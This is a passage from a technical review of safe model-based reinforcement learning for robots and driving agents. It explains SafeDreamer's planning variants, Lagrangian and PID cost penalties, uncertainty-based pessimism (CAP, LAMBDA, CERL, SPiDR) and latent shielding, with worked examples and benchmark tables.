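| 10 | 0.23 | careful | 20 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 0.22 | fast | 60 | 0.29 |

From round 11 on, the robot repeats a cycle of one fast round and seven careful ones. Its cost averages exactly 25, so it meets the constraint on average despite the reckless fast rounds. Neural-network policies usually change more gradually, but oscillation around the limit is a known weakness of the method.

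The first four rounds are a bigger problem for safe exploration, because the penalty weight starts too low and rises only after the robot exceeds its cost budget. A model-free agent has real accidents during those rounds, whereas an agent with a world model can estimate J_C from imagined rollouts and adjust its policy many times between real episodes. Huang and colleagues give this as a main reason for using a world model, since model-free methods need a great deal of real experience to satisfy a tight limit. The drawback is that the penalty weight then depends on the model's accuracy. If the model misses a hazard, the predicted cost stays under budget and the weight falls, even if the agent is doing serious harm.

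SafeDreamer uses two refinements of the basic update. The PID Lagrangian, which Adam Stooke and colleagues published in 2020, borrows a standard controller from engineering and sets the price to

$$\lambda=\max(0,\;K_P P+K_I I+K_D D).$$

P is the current excess over the cost limit, I is the running total of past excesses, D is the increase in cost since the last episode (or zero if cost fell), and the K's are fixed weights. The basic update corresponds to the I term alone. The P term makes the Lagrange multiplier rise as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and drop as soon as it comes back under, while the D term raises the multiplier as soon as cost starts to climb. The algorithm printed by Huang and colleagues adds D to the running total instead of the excess. That total could then never fall, so this is probably a misprint.

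The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term to the penalty. If Δ is the excess over the cost limit and λ is the current multiplier, the penalty is λΔ + μΔ²/2, and the new multiplier is λ + μΔ, or zero if that is negative. With a λ of 0.1, a μ of 0.05 and an excess of 4, the penalty is 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the multiplier rises to 0.3. The squared term penalises a large excess strongly even before the multiplier has risen. The weight μ grows slowly during training, so the same excess leads to a larger correction later on.

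### What came before SafeDreamer

Several earlier agents had some of SafeDreamer's parts. In 2020, Zuxin Liu and colleagues combined an ensemble of networks with a planner that samples action sequences and rejects those for which a separate decision-tree model predicts a high cost. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov point out that this agent has no memory, so it can't handle tasks that require remembering something no longer in view.

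MBPPO-Lagrangian, which Ashish Jayant and Shalabh Bhatnagar published in 2022, trains PPO with the self-adjusting penalty on rollouts generated by an ensemble of learned models. It doesn't plan or take images as input. Latyshev and colleagues say its reliance on hand-designed distance readings makes it harder to apply to other tasks.

Two other agents from 2022 did learn from images. Safe SLAC learns a compressed representation of the camera view and applies a Lagrangian penalty, but it doesn't use imagined rollouts. LAMBDA accounts for the model's uncertainty and trains its policy on rollouts imagined by the first version of Dreamer. According to Huang and colleagues, that version was less stable than DreamerV3 and poorly suited to planning. They built SafeDreamer on DreamerV3 so that one agent could plan, use a Lagrangian penalty and accept either images or a short list of sensor readings.

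### Planning by sampling and rejecting

The first variant, OSRP (online safety-reward planning), uses the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced in 2018. Before every real action, the planner searches for a good sequence of 15 actions.

The planner begins with a normal distribution over actions for each of the 15 steps, wide enough to include very different behaviour. It draws 500 action sequences from these distributions and another 25 from a policy network, which gives the search some sensible starting points. The world model then simulates each sequence and predicts the reward and cost at every step.

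Fifteen steps of reward are a poor guide to a 1,000-step episode, so the planner also uses a critic that estimates future reward. It blends the critic's estimates with the predicted rewards at each step of the rollout, and its settings put roughly half of the weight on the estimate for the last state.

The planner handles cost differently. It adds up the predicted costs over the H steps of the plan and assumes that they would continue at the same rate for the whole episode of L steps:

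$$\hat J_C=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat c_t .$$

SafeDreamer's planner extrapolates the predicted cost of a 15-step plan to a 1,000-step episode. Ignoring a slight discount on later costs, a plan with a single predicted cost of 1 has an estimated episode cost of 1,000/15, or about 67. With SafeDreamer's budget of 2.0, the planner accepts a plan only if its predicted costs add up to less than 0.03. Even with the usual Safety Gym budget of 25, the total would have to stay below 0.375. The budget was meant to limit an average, but the extrapolation means it nearly bans any predicted contact within the next 15 steps.

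That makes the planner cautious about nearby hazards but very sensitive to small errors in the cost head. In the first version of their work, Huang and colleagues found that both planning variants struggled to learn in some environments when the budget was 1.0 or lower. They attributed this to the limited number of sequences the planner can sample. The variant that trains a policy without planning worked even with a budget of zero.

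The next step depends on how many plans pass the test. If enough of them do, the planner keeps only those and ranks them by predicted reward. If too few do, it goes back to the full set and ranks every plan by predicted cost, ignoring reward. Suppose the planner samples only five plans and requires at least two safe ones:

| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted cost in 15 steps | Estimated episode cost |
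|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.00 | 67 |
| B | 7 | 0.50 | 33 |
| C | 5 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| D | 3 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| E | 8 | 1.00 | 67 |

C and D pass, so the planner prefers C. If C's predicted cost were 0.04, only D would pass, and the planner would rank all five plans by cost and prefer D. This rule lets the agent act when too few plans pass, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen plan is safe. If every plan leads to a collision, the planner still picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

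The planner takes the best few plans and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their actions at each step. These define new distributions, which are narrower and closer to good behaviour. After six rounds of this, the planner draws one sequence from the final distributions and carries out its first action. Then it observes the result and starts again. With these settings, the agent imagines 525 rollouts of 15 steps in each round, or 47,250 imagined steps for each real one.

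The extrapolation also fails when a plan is free of cost for 15 steps and leads to a crash on the sixteenth, because it estimates the plan's cost as zero. For example, a car might be moving at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 10.5 metres ahead, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second and a planner that chooses ten actions a second. The car stops half a metre short if it brakes now, but if it waits one step, braking can no longer prevent a crash, which happens during the seventeenth step. A 15-step planner would find no cost in waiting and might choose it for the small gain in distance.

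### Adding a price to the plan

The second variant, OSRP-Lag, addresses this problem with a cost critic. The planner still uses the 15-step extrapolation to decide which plans pass. When enough do, it ranks them by predicted reward minus λ times a long-term cost estimate, which includes the critic's estimate of costs beyond the end of the plan. If the critic has learned that a car in that position will crash, the plan that waits gets a lower score.

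The PID rule sets λ from the cost of each episode, so harm that the model failed to predict can still raise λ. Huang and colleagues cap λ at 0.75, so one unit of expected cost cancels at most 0.75 units of reward. The critic can therefore change how plans are ranked but can't exclude one. A plan that passes the short test and earns enough extra reward will still be chosen, even if the critic predicts that it will end in a collision.

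### Training the policy in the background

In background safety-reward planning (BSRP-Lag), SafeDreamer trains a policy network on 15-step rollouts imagined by the world model. One critic estimates future reward beyond the end of each rollout, and another estimates future cost. The policy learns to increase reward and decrease cost, and the augmented Lagrangian sets the balance between them. To choose an action, the agent needs only one pass through the policy network, which takes much less compute than a search, but no planner looks ahead to reject bad actions.

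All three variants predict 15 steps ahead, although the model can generate longer sequences. Huang and colleagues show examples where the model was given 25 frames and then predicted the next 45 steps from the actions alone. In one, it correctly predicted crates that had not yet come into view. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model predicts a hazard's position correctly after 45 steps.

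### How well the finished agents do

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot sees only 64-by-64-pixel images. They recorded the world-model agents' results after one or two million steps, depending on the task, and averaged each agent's scores over ten test episodes. SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA but incurred 90.5 per cent less cost. In two of the easier tasks, it matched the reward of plain DreamerV3, which ignores cost, while keeping its cost close to zero.

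Huang and colleagues also compared SafeDreamer with model-free methods trained for eight million steps. SafeDreamer earned 2.3 times as much reward as PPO with the self-adjusting penalty, at 89.9 per cent lower cost. The model-free methods also had a cost limit of 2.0 instead of the usual 25, which the researchers acknowledge is hard for them.

The most informative comparison is with a planner that used the simulator itself, rather than a learned model, to predict the result of each action, so its predictions were exact. It also looked 15 steps ahead but had no critic. In the two tasks with dense or moving obstacles, it struggled to stay safe. Huang and colleagues conclude that it needed a cost critic to account for costs beyond its horizon. It sampled only 150 sequences at a time, against SafeDreamer's 500, so a weaker search may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that perfect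 predictions over a short horizon can be less useful than imperfect ones combined with an estimate of what comes later.

On two tasks that used sensor readings instead of images, SafeDreamer reduced cost while its reward kept rising, whereas MBPPO-Lagrangian's reward stopped improving once its cost began to fall. The researchers rearranged the sensor readings in these tasks to make the environment easier for a model to learn, and they gave every agent in the image tasks a rear view as well as a forward one. The comparisons within the paper are still fair, but these changes mean the scores aren't directly comparable with results from the original Safety Gym set-up.

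SafeDreamer also tests BSRP-Lag on two racing games. In Car Racing, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which a wheel skids. In FormulaOne, the car must reach a goal without touching barriers or fences.

| Game | DreamerV3 reward | SafeDreamer reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

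The safe agent gave up less than 2 per cent of its reward in Car Racing, so nearly all of that skidding was unnecessary. In FormulaOne it gave up 21 per cent.

MetaDrive, a driving simulator, is closer to the example of the car and the pedestrian. After four million training steps, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives and had learned to stop and wait when the traffic ahead was dense. A version of PPO with penalties built into its reward arrived 72 per cent of the time. SafeDreamer's average cost was 2.2 per drive, compared with 14.1 for PPO, where each unit is a step in which the car collided with something or left the road. SafeDreamer's cost was close to its budget of two, but a driver who hit something or ran off the road on most trips would not be considered safe. The agent also trained and was tested on the same stretch of road, with only the positions of the vehicles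 changing.

The ablations, which change one part of the agent at a time, show how much the agent depends on its world model. Without the loss term that trains the model to reconstruct the image, reward rose more slowly and cost didn't fall at all. This suggests that the cost head had relied on details the model kept only because it had to reconstruct the image. Giving the rare unsafe steps more weight when training the cost head also seemed to help, though the best weight depends on how often costs occur in the environment. Lowering the cost budget brought cost closer to zero but tended to lower reward too.

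### The cost paid during training

Nearly all of these figures describe the finished agent. Huang and colleagues also measured the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. OSRP-Lag's cost rate was 33.3 per cent lower than OSRP's and 30.4 per cent lower than BSRP-Lag's, so combining the planner with the Lagrange multiplier and the critic made learning safer. But they show the cost rates only as plots, and a reader can't work out from the percentages how many collisions the agent had. They write that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the beginning of training, though their conclusion describes the aim more narrowly, as a policy with minimal cost after training.

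Latyshev and colleagues trained SafeDreamer on seven tasks for five million steps each, using sensor readings instead of images. For comparison, they also trained TD-MPC2, a world-model planner that ignores cost. The training cost in the table is the cost rate multiplied by 1,000, so it can be compared with the budget for a 1,000-step episode.

| Robot and task | TD-MPC2 reward | SafeDreamer reward | TD-MPC2 training cost | SafeDreamer training cost | SafeDreamer final cost |
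|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 51.5 | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| Point, Goal 2 | 27.4 | 5.2 | 164.1 | 22.1 | 0 |
| Point, Push 1 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Point, Button 1 | 33.4 | 0.1 | 121.9 | 15.9 | 0.3 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 34.8 | 6.6 | 56.3 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Doggo, Goal 1 | 27.9 | 1.1 | 65.9 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Ant, Goal 1 | 61.0 | 0.2 | 68.2 | 21.8 | 0 |

In the second row, the finished agent had no violations, but during training it averaged 22.1 per thousand steps, or about 110,000 over five million steps. Across the seven tasks, the training total ranges from about 35,000 to 130,000. Even the lowest training violation rate is more than three times the limit of 2.0 that Huang and colleagues recommend.

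During training, SafeDreamer incurred 61 to 87 per cent less cost than an agent that ignores cost. Part of that reduction came from doing less, because in several tasks it earned almost no reward. A fairer comparison is with PPO and its self-adjusting fine, which had no world model but the same tight cost limit of 2. SafeDreamer's training cost was 28 to 60 per cent lower than PPO's in the first five tasks and about the same in the last two. So the world model does reduce the harm done while learning, but by less than comparisons of finished agents would suggest. The cost head and the cost critic also learn from the violations early in training.

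SafeDreamer's final performance is worse in the table than in its creators' results. In the first task, for which Huang and colleagues report high reward and almost no cost, Latyshev and colleagues measured a cost of 10.3 and less than half of TD-MPC2's reward. Different inputs may explain some of this, since Latyshev and colleagues used ordinary distance readings rather than images or the rearranged sensor data. They were also testing a competitor to their own method. They say that SafeDreamer couldn't collect data properly in the Ant task because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the task can end sooner, so its final cost of zero there isn't evidence of careful behaviour.

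The PPO results show that a stricter budget doesn't by itself make an agent safer. In Button 1, PPO's final cost was 33.6 with a budget of 25 and 43.7 with a budget of 2, while its reward fell from 3.7 to 0.2.

### Letting the limit move

Latyshev and colleagues, who later developed ITES, argue that the fixed limit in SafeDreamer's planner is a problem. They tested constrained cross-entropy planning with their own model, which predicts only three steps ahead.

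When the planner included the cost critic's long-term estimate, low limits stopped the agent from learning. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critic correctly predicts high costs everywhere and almost no plan meets the limit. Performance began to improve only when the estimates fell below the limit. Raising the limit let the agent explore, but violations increased steeply.

When the planner counted only the costs within its three steps, the agent had the opposite problem. It explored freely because costs are rare in the early data and the model therefore predicted few of them. The agent stayed safe only with an extremely small limit, which greatly reduced its reward. A limit of 1 allows about one violation every three steps, or roughly 70 in a 200-step episode. The smallest limit tested, 0.01, is equivalent to about 3.3 per thousand steps, close to SafeDreamer's budget of 2.0.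 The loss of reward at such limits may help explain why SafeDreamer earned so little in the same tests.

Their own agent, SPOWL, judges its plans against a cautious policy, trained with the augmented Lagrangian, instead of a fixed limit. Before each action, it imagines several rollouts of the policy and calculates their average predicted reward and cost. It then looks for plans that are at least as good as both averages. If it finds none, it falls back on the policy's own rollouts. It takes the first action of the resulting plan instead of the policy's action only if the critics rate it no worse for both reward and cost. In the tests, more than 60 per cent of SPOWL's actions came from planning.

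SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer in all seven tasks, including 19.0 against 1.1 for the four-legged Doggo and 38.9 against 0.2 for the Ant. Its final cost was between 0.3 and 5.4 per episode, but its training cost, between 10.3 and 28.6 per thousand steps, was lower than SafeDreamer's in only two tasks. A moving limit makes high training cost hard to avoid, because a plan only has to be as safe as the current policy, which is unsafe at first. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations early in training remain the main weakness.

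The experiments also show when planning helps. In the first Goal task, where the robot's movements are simple, planning alone achieved higher reward than the policy alone, although the model was slow to learn about costs. In the Push task, planning reduced the cost incurred during training, since looking ahead kept the robot from leaving the box in an awkward place. For Doggo, which has to control its legs before it can go anywhere, the policy learned faster, and planning caught up only towards the end of training.

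One SPOWL result seems to contradict SafeDreamer's ablations. SPOWL's world model doesn't reconstruct its observations, and when the researchers added reconstruction, safety didn't improve and reward fell sharply. This is probably because of the type of input. A short list of distance readings already contains the obstacles' positions, so reconstruction adds little, while an image model that isn't trained to reconstruct the scene can fail to encode a small hazard.

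SPOWL uses five networks to predict cost and averages their estimates when it trains the cost critic. Taking the lowest of the five led to dangerous underestimates, and taking the highest made the agent so cautious that its performance suffered.

### Cheaper planning and larger models

Oseni, Wang and colleagues designed *Nightmare Dreamer* to avoid the heavy computation that SafeDreamer's planner needs before each action. Their agent has two policies. The control policy is trained only to maximise reward. The safe policy learns to reduce cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, while imitating the control policy. A third network learns to tell the two policies' actions apart, and the safe policy is trained to make that difficult. Before each step, the agent imagines a short rollout of the control policy and adds up the predicted costs. If the total exceeds a set limit, the safe policy acts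 instead. This check needs only one imagined rollout, compared with thousands for SafeDreamer's planner.

Oseni and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which a robot earns reward for driving in a circle and incurs a cost for every step outside a boundary. After one million steps, their agent did at least as well as model-free methods trained for ten million, and its cost was close to zero. These tasks are among the simplest in the suite, and the boundary never moves. The paper doesn't compare the agent with SafeDreamer, so it isn't clear what the agent loses by considering only two options at each step. As printed, the formula for the weight on cost lowers the weight when cost is over the limit. This must be a mistake, since an agent trained that way would learn to ignore cost.

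SafeDreamer learns each task from scratch, so it makes unsafe mistakes again on each one. Huang and colleagues suggest pretraining the world model on stored data from many tasks. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) does something similar for driving alone. It trains a DreamerV3 model on recorded data that includes overhead images of the road. The policy then learns from rollouts the model imagines, which include safety estimates. Because training uses only recorded data, the agent has no accidents while it learns, but the recordings must contain enough dangerous situations for the safety estimates to be meaningful.

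*SafeDojo* (2026) applies safe reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Its world model generates video. SafeDojo learns its safety signal from data, and the paper classifies SMBPO's signal as hand-crafted.

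## Pessimism: counting uncertainty as danger

SafeDreamer accepts or rejects a plan based on the cost that a single world model predicts, even when little data supports the prediction. A pessimistic agent treats a lack of data as a danger. It judges a plan either by the plausible model that predicts the worst outcome, or by the predicted cost plus a penalty for uncertainty.

### Why the average prediction misleads

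As in SMBPO, averaging over models can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. Suppose four models predict that a plan will have a cost of 15 and a fifth predicts 60. The average of 24 meets a budget of 25, but if the fifth model is right, the real cost is more than double the budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in robots that train in many randomly varied simulators, where a policy can stay within the budget on average over the simulators and still exceed it in the real world.

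Searching for the best plan makes this worse. Suppose 100 plans each have a true cost of 30, and the model's predictions are too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 5. About 16 of the plans will then have a predicted cost below the budget of 25. The agent chooses among those 16, all of which are actually over budget. The errors cancel out across all 100 plans, but the agent accepts only plans whose cost the model underestimated.

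The first remedy is to require that the plan stays within budget under every plausible model:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi,f)\le d .$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of plausible models, such as the band around a calibrated model's mean. Searching this set exactly is intractable, according to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), so practical agents check only a few sampled models. These samples can miss the models that predict an accident. If one plausible model in ten predicts one, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of five random samples will.

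The second remedy keeps one set of predictions and raises the cost of every step:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u is the model's uncertainty about the result of the action and λ is a weight. Take a plan with a predicted cost of 0.02 per step, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5. The charge is 0.05 per step, so the pessimistic cost is 0.07. Over 1,000 steps the estimate rises from 20 to 70, and a plan that met a budget of 25 now breaks it.

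### From one step's error to a bound on total cost

A large enough uncertainty penalty guarantees that the estimated cost is never below the true cost. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) proves this by comparing a policy's value under the learned model with its value under the true one.

The argument is easiest to follow with a series of mixed rollouts. In the first rollout, every step happens in the real environment. In the second, the model generates the first step and reality supplies the rest. In the third, the model generates the first two steps, and so on until the whole rollout is imaginary. Two neighbouring rollouts differ in a single step, where one draws the next state from the true dynamics T and the other draws it from the model T̂. Both then continue in reality. If V(s′) is the real future cost from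 state s′, the gap between the neighbours is the difference between the average V under T and the average V under T̂. Adding up all the gaps gives

$$J_c(T)=J_c(\hat T)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}V(s')\Big)\right].$$

The states in the sum are those the policy visits inside the model, so the agent needs no real rollouts to generate them. It cannot compute the inner difference, because it knows neither T nor V, but it may be able to limit it. Suppose that u(s, a) is at least as large as the distance between the two predictions, and that b is the most that one unit of distance can add to future cost. The inner difference is then at most b·u, and

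$$J_c(T)\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma b\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the model's predicted cost when an uncertainty penalty, with weight λ = γb, is added at every step. Any policy that keeps this total within the budget therefore also keeps its real cost within the budget.

Choosing a weight of 0.5 when the uncertainty is 0.1 assumes that the model's error in one step can add at most 0.05 to the real future cost. That limit may be plausible on an empty road, but it is far too low where a small error decides whether the car stops before reaching the pedestrian.

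Weights that come with a proof are much larger. For dynamics with normally distributed noise, Wendl and colleagues derive

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}.$$

C̄ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel's maximum value, d_S is the number of coordinates in the state, β sets the width of the plausible band, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. σ is in the denominator because noise makes two models' predictions overlap more, so confusing the models matters less. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, four coordinates, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.1 would add 594 to the cost of each step, although the real cost of a step cannot exceed 1.

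### CAP: adjusting the weight from real costs

The penalty that Ma and colleagues derive for small, countable problems has the same defect. For a grid with 64 squares and four moves, at 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.28 for a move the agent has tried 1,000 times. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of up to 1 per step, the penalty could reach 28 per step. They acknowledge that such a penalty may leave no acceptable policy.

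Their method, CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), therefore uses a smaller charge and adjusts its weight κ after each real episode:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

J_c is now the cost the agent actually incurred. The rule has the same form as the basic update of a Lagrange multiplier, but κ changes the agent's estimate of the cost rather than the weight given to it. If the model has been too optimistic, real costs exceed the budget and κ rises, which makes the agent's cost estimates more cautious. The guarantee no longer holds, because κ might not rise until after a policy has exceeded the budget.

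Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random grid worlds. It never broke the limit during training and came close to the best possible reward. Without the penalty, the agent also approached the best reward but had the most violations. Fixed penalty weights led to worse policies and some violations, because a weight that was too low for one grid was too high for another.

For larger problems, CAP plans with the constrained cross-entropy method, which SafeDreamer's planner also uses. One test used the HalfCheetah running robot with a speed limit added, and another used Car Racing with images as input, where any skid counts as a violation. The table compares CAP with two model-free methods, PPO with a self-adjusting penalty and FOCOPS. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

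| Task and cost limit | Method | Reward | Final cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 152 | CAP | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 of 100 |
| | PPO with fine | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 of 1,000 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Car Racing, 0 | CAP | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| | PPO with fine | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
| | FOCOPS | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |

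CAP learned with a fifth to a tenth of the real experience, which accounts for much of its advantage in total violations. On HalfCheetah, the model-free methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes, but only because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. In Car Racing, CAP skidded in almost half of its training episodes. PPO with the fine eventually stopped skidding, but it earned less reward than random driving.

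CAP also measures uncertainty differently in the two tests. In Car Racing, it uses the disagreement among several networks. On HalfCheetah, it uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. Like any network's predicted variance, that number can be small in a state the agent has never visited, where the penalty matters most.

### Newer versions of the charge

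CAP's results date from 2021, but later methods still use its basic idea. SPiDR applies it to policies that train in simulators. Besides the simulator that moves the robot, it runs several others with different physical settings, such as friction, and penalizes the variance of the next states they predict. In one example with a four-legged robot, this variance rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. According to As and colleagues, the resulting policies stayed within their limits on two real robots without any training on those robots. Their proof assumes that the gap between simulation and reality is bounded. A fault shared by all the simulators would produce no disagreement, and therefore no penalty.

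Wendl and colleagues use the uncertainty penalty in SOOPER, a 2026 method that also switches to a cautious policy when the pessimistic estimate gets too high. They trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three obstacles. Over five runs, the car's reward roughly doubled while its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The cautious policy contributed to that result, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

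Some recent formulas look similar but do not give an upper bound. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, define risk as a weighted average of predicted cost and uncertainty, each scaled between 0 and 1. With equal weights, a predicted cost of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 give a risk of 0.5, so the action looks safer than it would from predicted cost alone. Their measure also includes the randomness of traffic. They use it as well to widen the margins around other vehicles and to shorten imagined rollouts when the model's uncertainty is high.

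### LAMBDA: the worst of five models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents LAMBDA, an agent that takes the other route and looks for a model that predicts a bad outcome. LAMBDA learns a single recurrent latent model from camera images. During training, it tracks the average and spread of the network's weights to get an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the models that fit the data. This takes less memory and computation than training a full ensemble.

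At each update, LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from this distribution, imagines 15-step rollouts with each, and uses critics to estimate their long-term reward and cost. It then trains the policy with the augmented Lagrangian, using the highest of the five cost estimates and the highest of the five reward estimates, which may come from different models. Using the highest reward estimate encourages the agent to try promising behaviour.

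Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25, running each task for one or two million steps. The training column shows the cost rate multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Reward | Final cost | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| Point, Goal 2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| Point, Push 1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
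| Point, Button 1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Doggo, Goal 1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison whose final policy met the limit in all six tasks, but during training its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 in five of them. Its cost rate averaged 47 per cent of plain PPO's, compared with 41 per cent for PPO with the self-adjusting penalty, so judging by the worst of five models did not make each step of learning safer than the penalty did. The paper by As and colleagues leaves safety during learning as an open question.

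They also compared LAMBDA with a version that averaged the five models' predictions. The averaging version found less safe and less rewarding policies, and it failed to learn the Button task. But it averaged the reward as well as the cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pessimism about safety.

SafeDreamer achieved its far lower final cost without any worst-case estimate, so a trained agent can be safe without pessimism if it has had enough accidents to learn from. Pessimism matters more for reducing accidents during training.

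### CERL: a price that rises before the limit

LAMBDA's multiplier, like any Lagrange multiplier, starts low and rises only when the estimated cost is over budget. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, replace it with a barrier that acts earlier. Their agent, CERL, trains an ensemble of latent models and takes the highest cost that any of them predicts, J_c^worst. Written with a budget d, it maximises

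$$J(\pi)+\eta\ln\big(d-J_c^{\text{worst}}(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, which would suit a loss to be minimised but would push a maximising agent towards the limit.) The direction of each policy update is

$$\nabla J-\frac{\eta}{d-J_c^{\text{worst}}}\,\nabla J_c^{\text{worst}},$$

so the fraction is the price of a unit of cost. With a budget of 25 and an η of 0.1, the price is 0.005 when the worst-case cost is 5, 0.02 when it is 20, 0.1 when it is 24 and 1 when it is 24.9. The agent slows down as it nears the limit and does not have to cross it first.

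A large update could still jump over the barrier. CERL's optimiser, which Ilnura Usmanova and colleagues designed, therefore shortens its steps near the limit, based on how quickly the reward and cost can change. It guarantees that every policy along the way stays within the limit if the first policy is safe, the reward and cost functions are smooth enough, and the gradient estimates are correct on average. These conditions are hard to verify in practice, which As and colleagues admit.

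In theory, barrier methods also learn slowly. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) reports that the earlier general analysis requires a number of samples proportional to ε⁻⁷ to come within ε of a point where small changes no longer help, so halving ε multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 128. Even then, that point may not be the best policy. The paper seeks stronger guarantees for constrained problems without relying on a simulator.

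CERL's experiments used three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot, camera images and more obstacles than usual. The budget was 25, and each method had five runs of five million steps. Only CERL stayed within the budget throughout learning. LAMBDA and CPO, a model-free method, each needed about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get within it. CERL's final reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's in the Goal task.

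As and colleagues credit the barrier for much of this, but CERL also estimates uncertainty with an ensemble and LAMBDA does not, so the experiment cannot isolate the barrier's effect. The learning curves show the median of the five runs, which can be under the limit while two runs are over it.

### An agent too cautious to learn

In the earlier example, the plan would meet the budget only if the model's uncertainty fell from 0.1 to 0.01. If uncertainty shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, as CAP assumes for small problems, that takes 100 times as much data. But a pessimistic agent won't try the plan, so the uncertainty stays at 0.1 unless the agent learns about the plan indirectly. The agent can then keep rejecting the plan even if its true cost is 20, as with a filter's false alarms.

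Ma and colleagues saw this in practice. The agent largely failed to learn to earn reward in either HalfCheetah or Car Racing when κ was fixed at 10, while at 0 or 0.1 it learned but often broke the limit. SPiDR's penalty has a similar drawback, since it can keep a robot away from places that are rewarding and safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

CAP's adjustable weight, κ, partly solves this problem. An agent that stays put incurs no cost, so κ falls until some plan passes the test. With a budget of 25 and an α of 0.001, κ would fall by 0.025 after each harmless episode, and it would take 18 episodes to go from 0.5 to 0.05, where the example plan just meets its budget. By then the agent has become less cautious without learning anything new about the plan, so if the plan is dangerous, the agent will find out by trying it. When the budget is zero, as in Car Racing, the real cost can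 never be below it, so κ can never fall.

The worst-case methods have no such release. Wendl and colleagues point out that the best policy may at first lie outside the set of policies that are safe under every plausible model. An agent that only seeks reward within that set may repeat what it already does well and collect little data about anything else. *ACTSAFE* makes this criticism of CERL and argues that an agent must also choose safe policies for what it can learn from them, even when they earn little reward.

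## Checking each action against the model before it is taken

LAMBDA and CERL evaluate a whole policy by its predicted total cost, so a policy can pass and still take a dangerous action in a rare situation. A filter that checks each proposed action and replaces the risky ones can catch such cases, whether a learned policy or a person proposes the actions.

Researchers call this shielding. In the classical version, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018, a designer writes a formal safety rule, such as "don't collide, and stop at red lights", and a simplified model of everything in the environment that affects it. A program then works out which actions could break the rule. The shield is guaranteed to work if the model is right, but nobody can write such a model for a busy street. A later version, bounded prescience shielding, looks ahead in the simulator that runs the agent's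 environment, so it works only where a simulator exists. Shielding with a learned world model requires neither a handwritten model nor a simulator, but it is no longer guaranteed to work.

### Imagining where the action leads

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which runs the check inside a Dreamer agent's world model. An extra network labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. Before every real action, the shield simulates several short rollouts that start with the proposed action and then follow the policy with a little noise added. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, the shield checks other actions until it finds one that passes. If none passes, the agent acts at random, which is a poor response when it could brake instead.

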